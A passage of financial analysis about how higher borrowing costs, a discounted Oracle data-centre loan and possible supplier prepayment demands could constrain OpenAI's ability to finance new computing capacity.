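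Under contracts already signed, the supplier probably bears most of this extra cost, although some contracts may let it pass the cost on. Oracle also says it has already raised what it needs for OpenAI. When negotiating new contracts, a supplier can charge more or decline to build. If ten gigawatts of new capacity were financed entirely with debt, borrowing at 8.47% instead of 6% would add about $12 billion a year in interest, which is more than the shortfall in OpenAI's round.

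Banks may also have less room for new loans. Dubitsky reports that an $18 billion loan for an Oracle data centre in New Mexico was trading at about 90 cents on the dollar. A bank that had planned to sell its part of the loan and lend the money again would have to accept a loss of about 10% or keep the loan on its books. Either way, it would probably be more cautious about lending for the next data centre.

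Nervous suppliers could also protect themselves by asking for money in advance. If they asked OpenAI to prepay a tenth of the construction cost, each new gigawatt would require $5 billion up front, and two gigawatts would require $10 billion, more than the $9 billion shortfall. OpenAI could pay this from its reserves for a while, but how much new capacity it could order would depend much more directly on the cash it raised from investors than it does now.
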